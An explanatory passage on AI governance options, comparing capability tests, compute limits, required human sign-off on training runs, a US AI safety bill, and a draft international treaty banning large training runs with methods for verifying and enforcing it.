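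A limit on capability needs a test hard enough that the systems it measures don't get perfect scores. If Larkfield's next system also solved 200 problems out of 200, its measured growth would be zero, even if it were ten times as good at finding flaws in real software. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they have to tighten as methods become more efficient. A rule that a named person must approve every training run is easier still to check, and the signature can be verified however capable the system is. It is less certain that the signature reflects a meaningful review. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume of AI work already forces reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping it and handing the review to other AI systems.

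The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It would also leave states free to go further, and Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The usual argument against one country adopting such limits alone is that neither federal nor state limits would slow a company in another country.

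### Prohibition by treaty

A treaty could apply the same limit to everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published by MIRI researchers in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Larkfield's run was 300 times over the limit. Nobody would have to decide whether its system was dangerous, because the run itself would be the offence. But the ban would also cover many harmless models, including many that people use today. No government has adopted the draft.

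States would need to check on each other without exposing every commercial and military secret. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods. Some rely on security features in AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. Using several at once would make cheating harder, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment. Chan and colleagues recommend funding this research now and starting with easier steps, such as sharing incident reports.

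Inspectors who found a forbidden training run could only report it. The other states would then have to choose between cutting off the offender's chip supply, threatening sabotage and restarting their own projects. If the treaty left that choice until after the breach, a state that expected to gain a decisive advantage would have little reason to fear the penalty.
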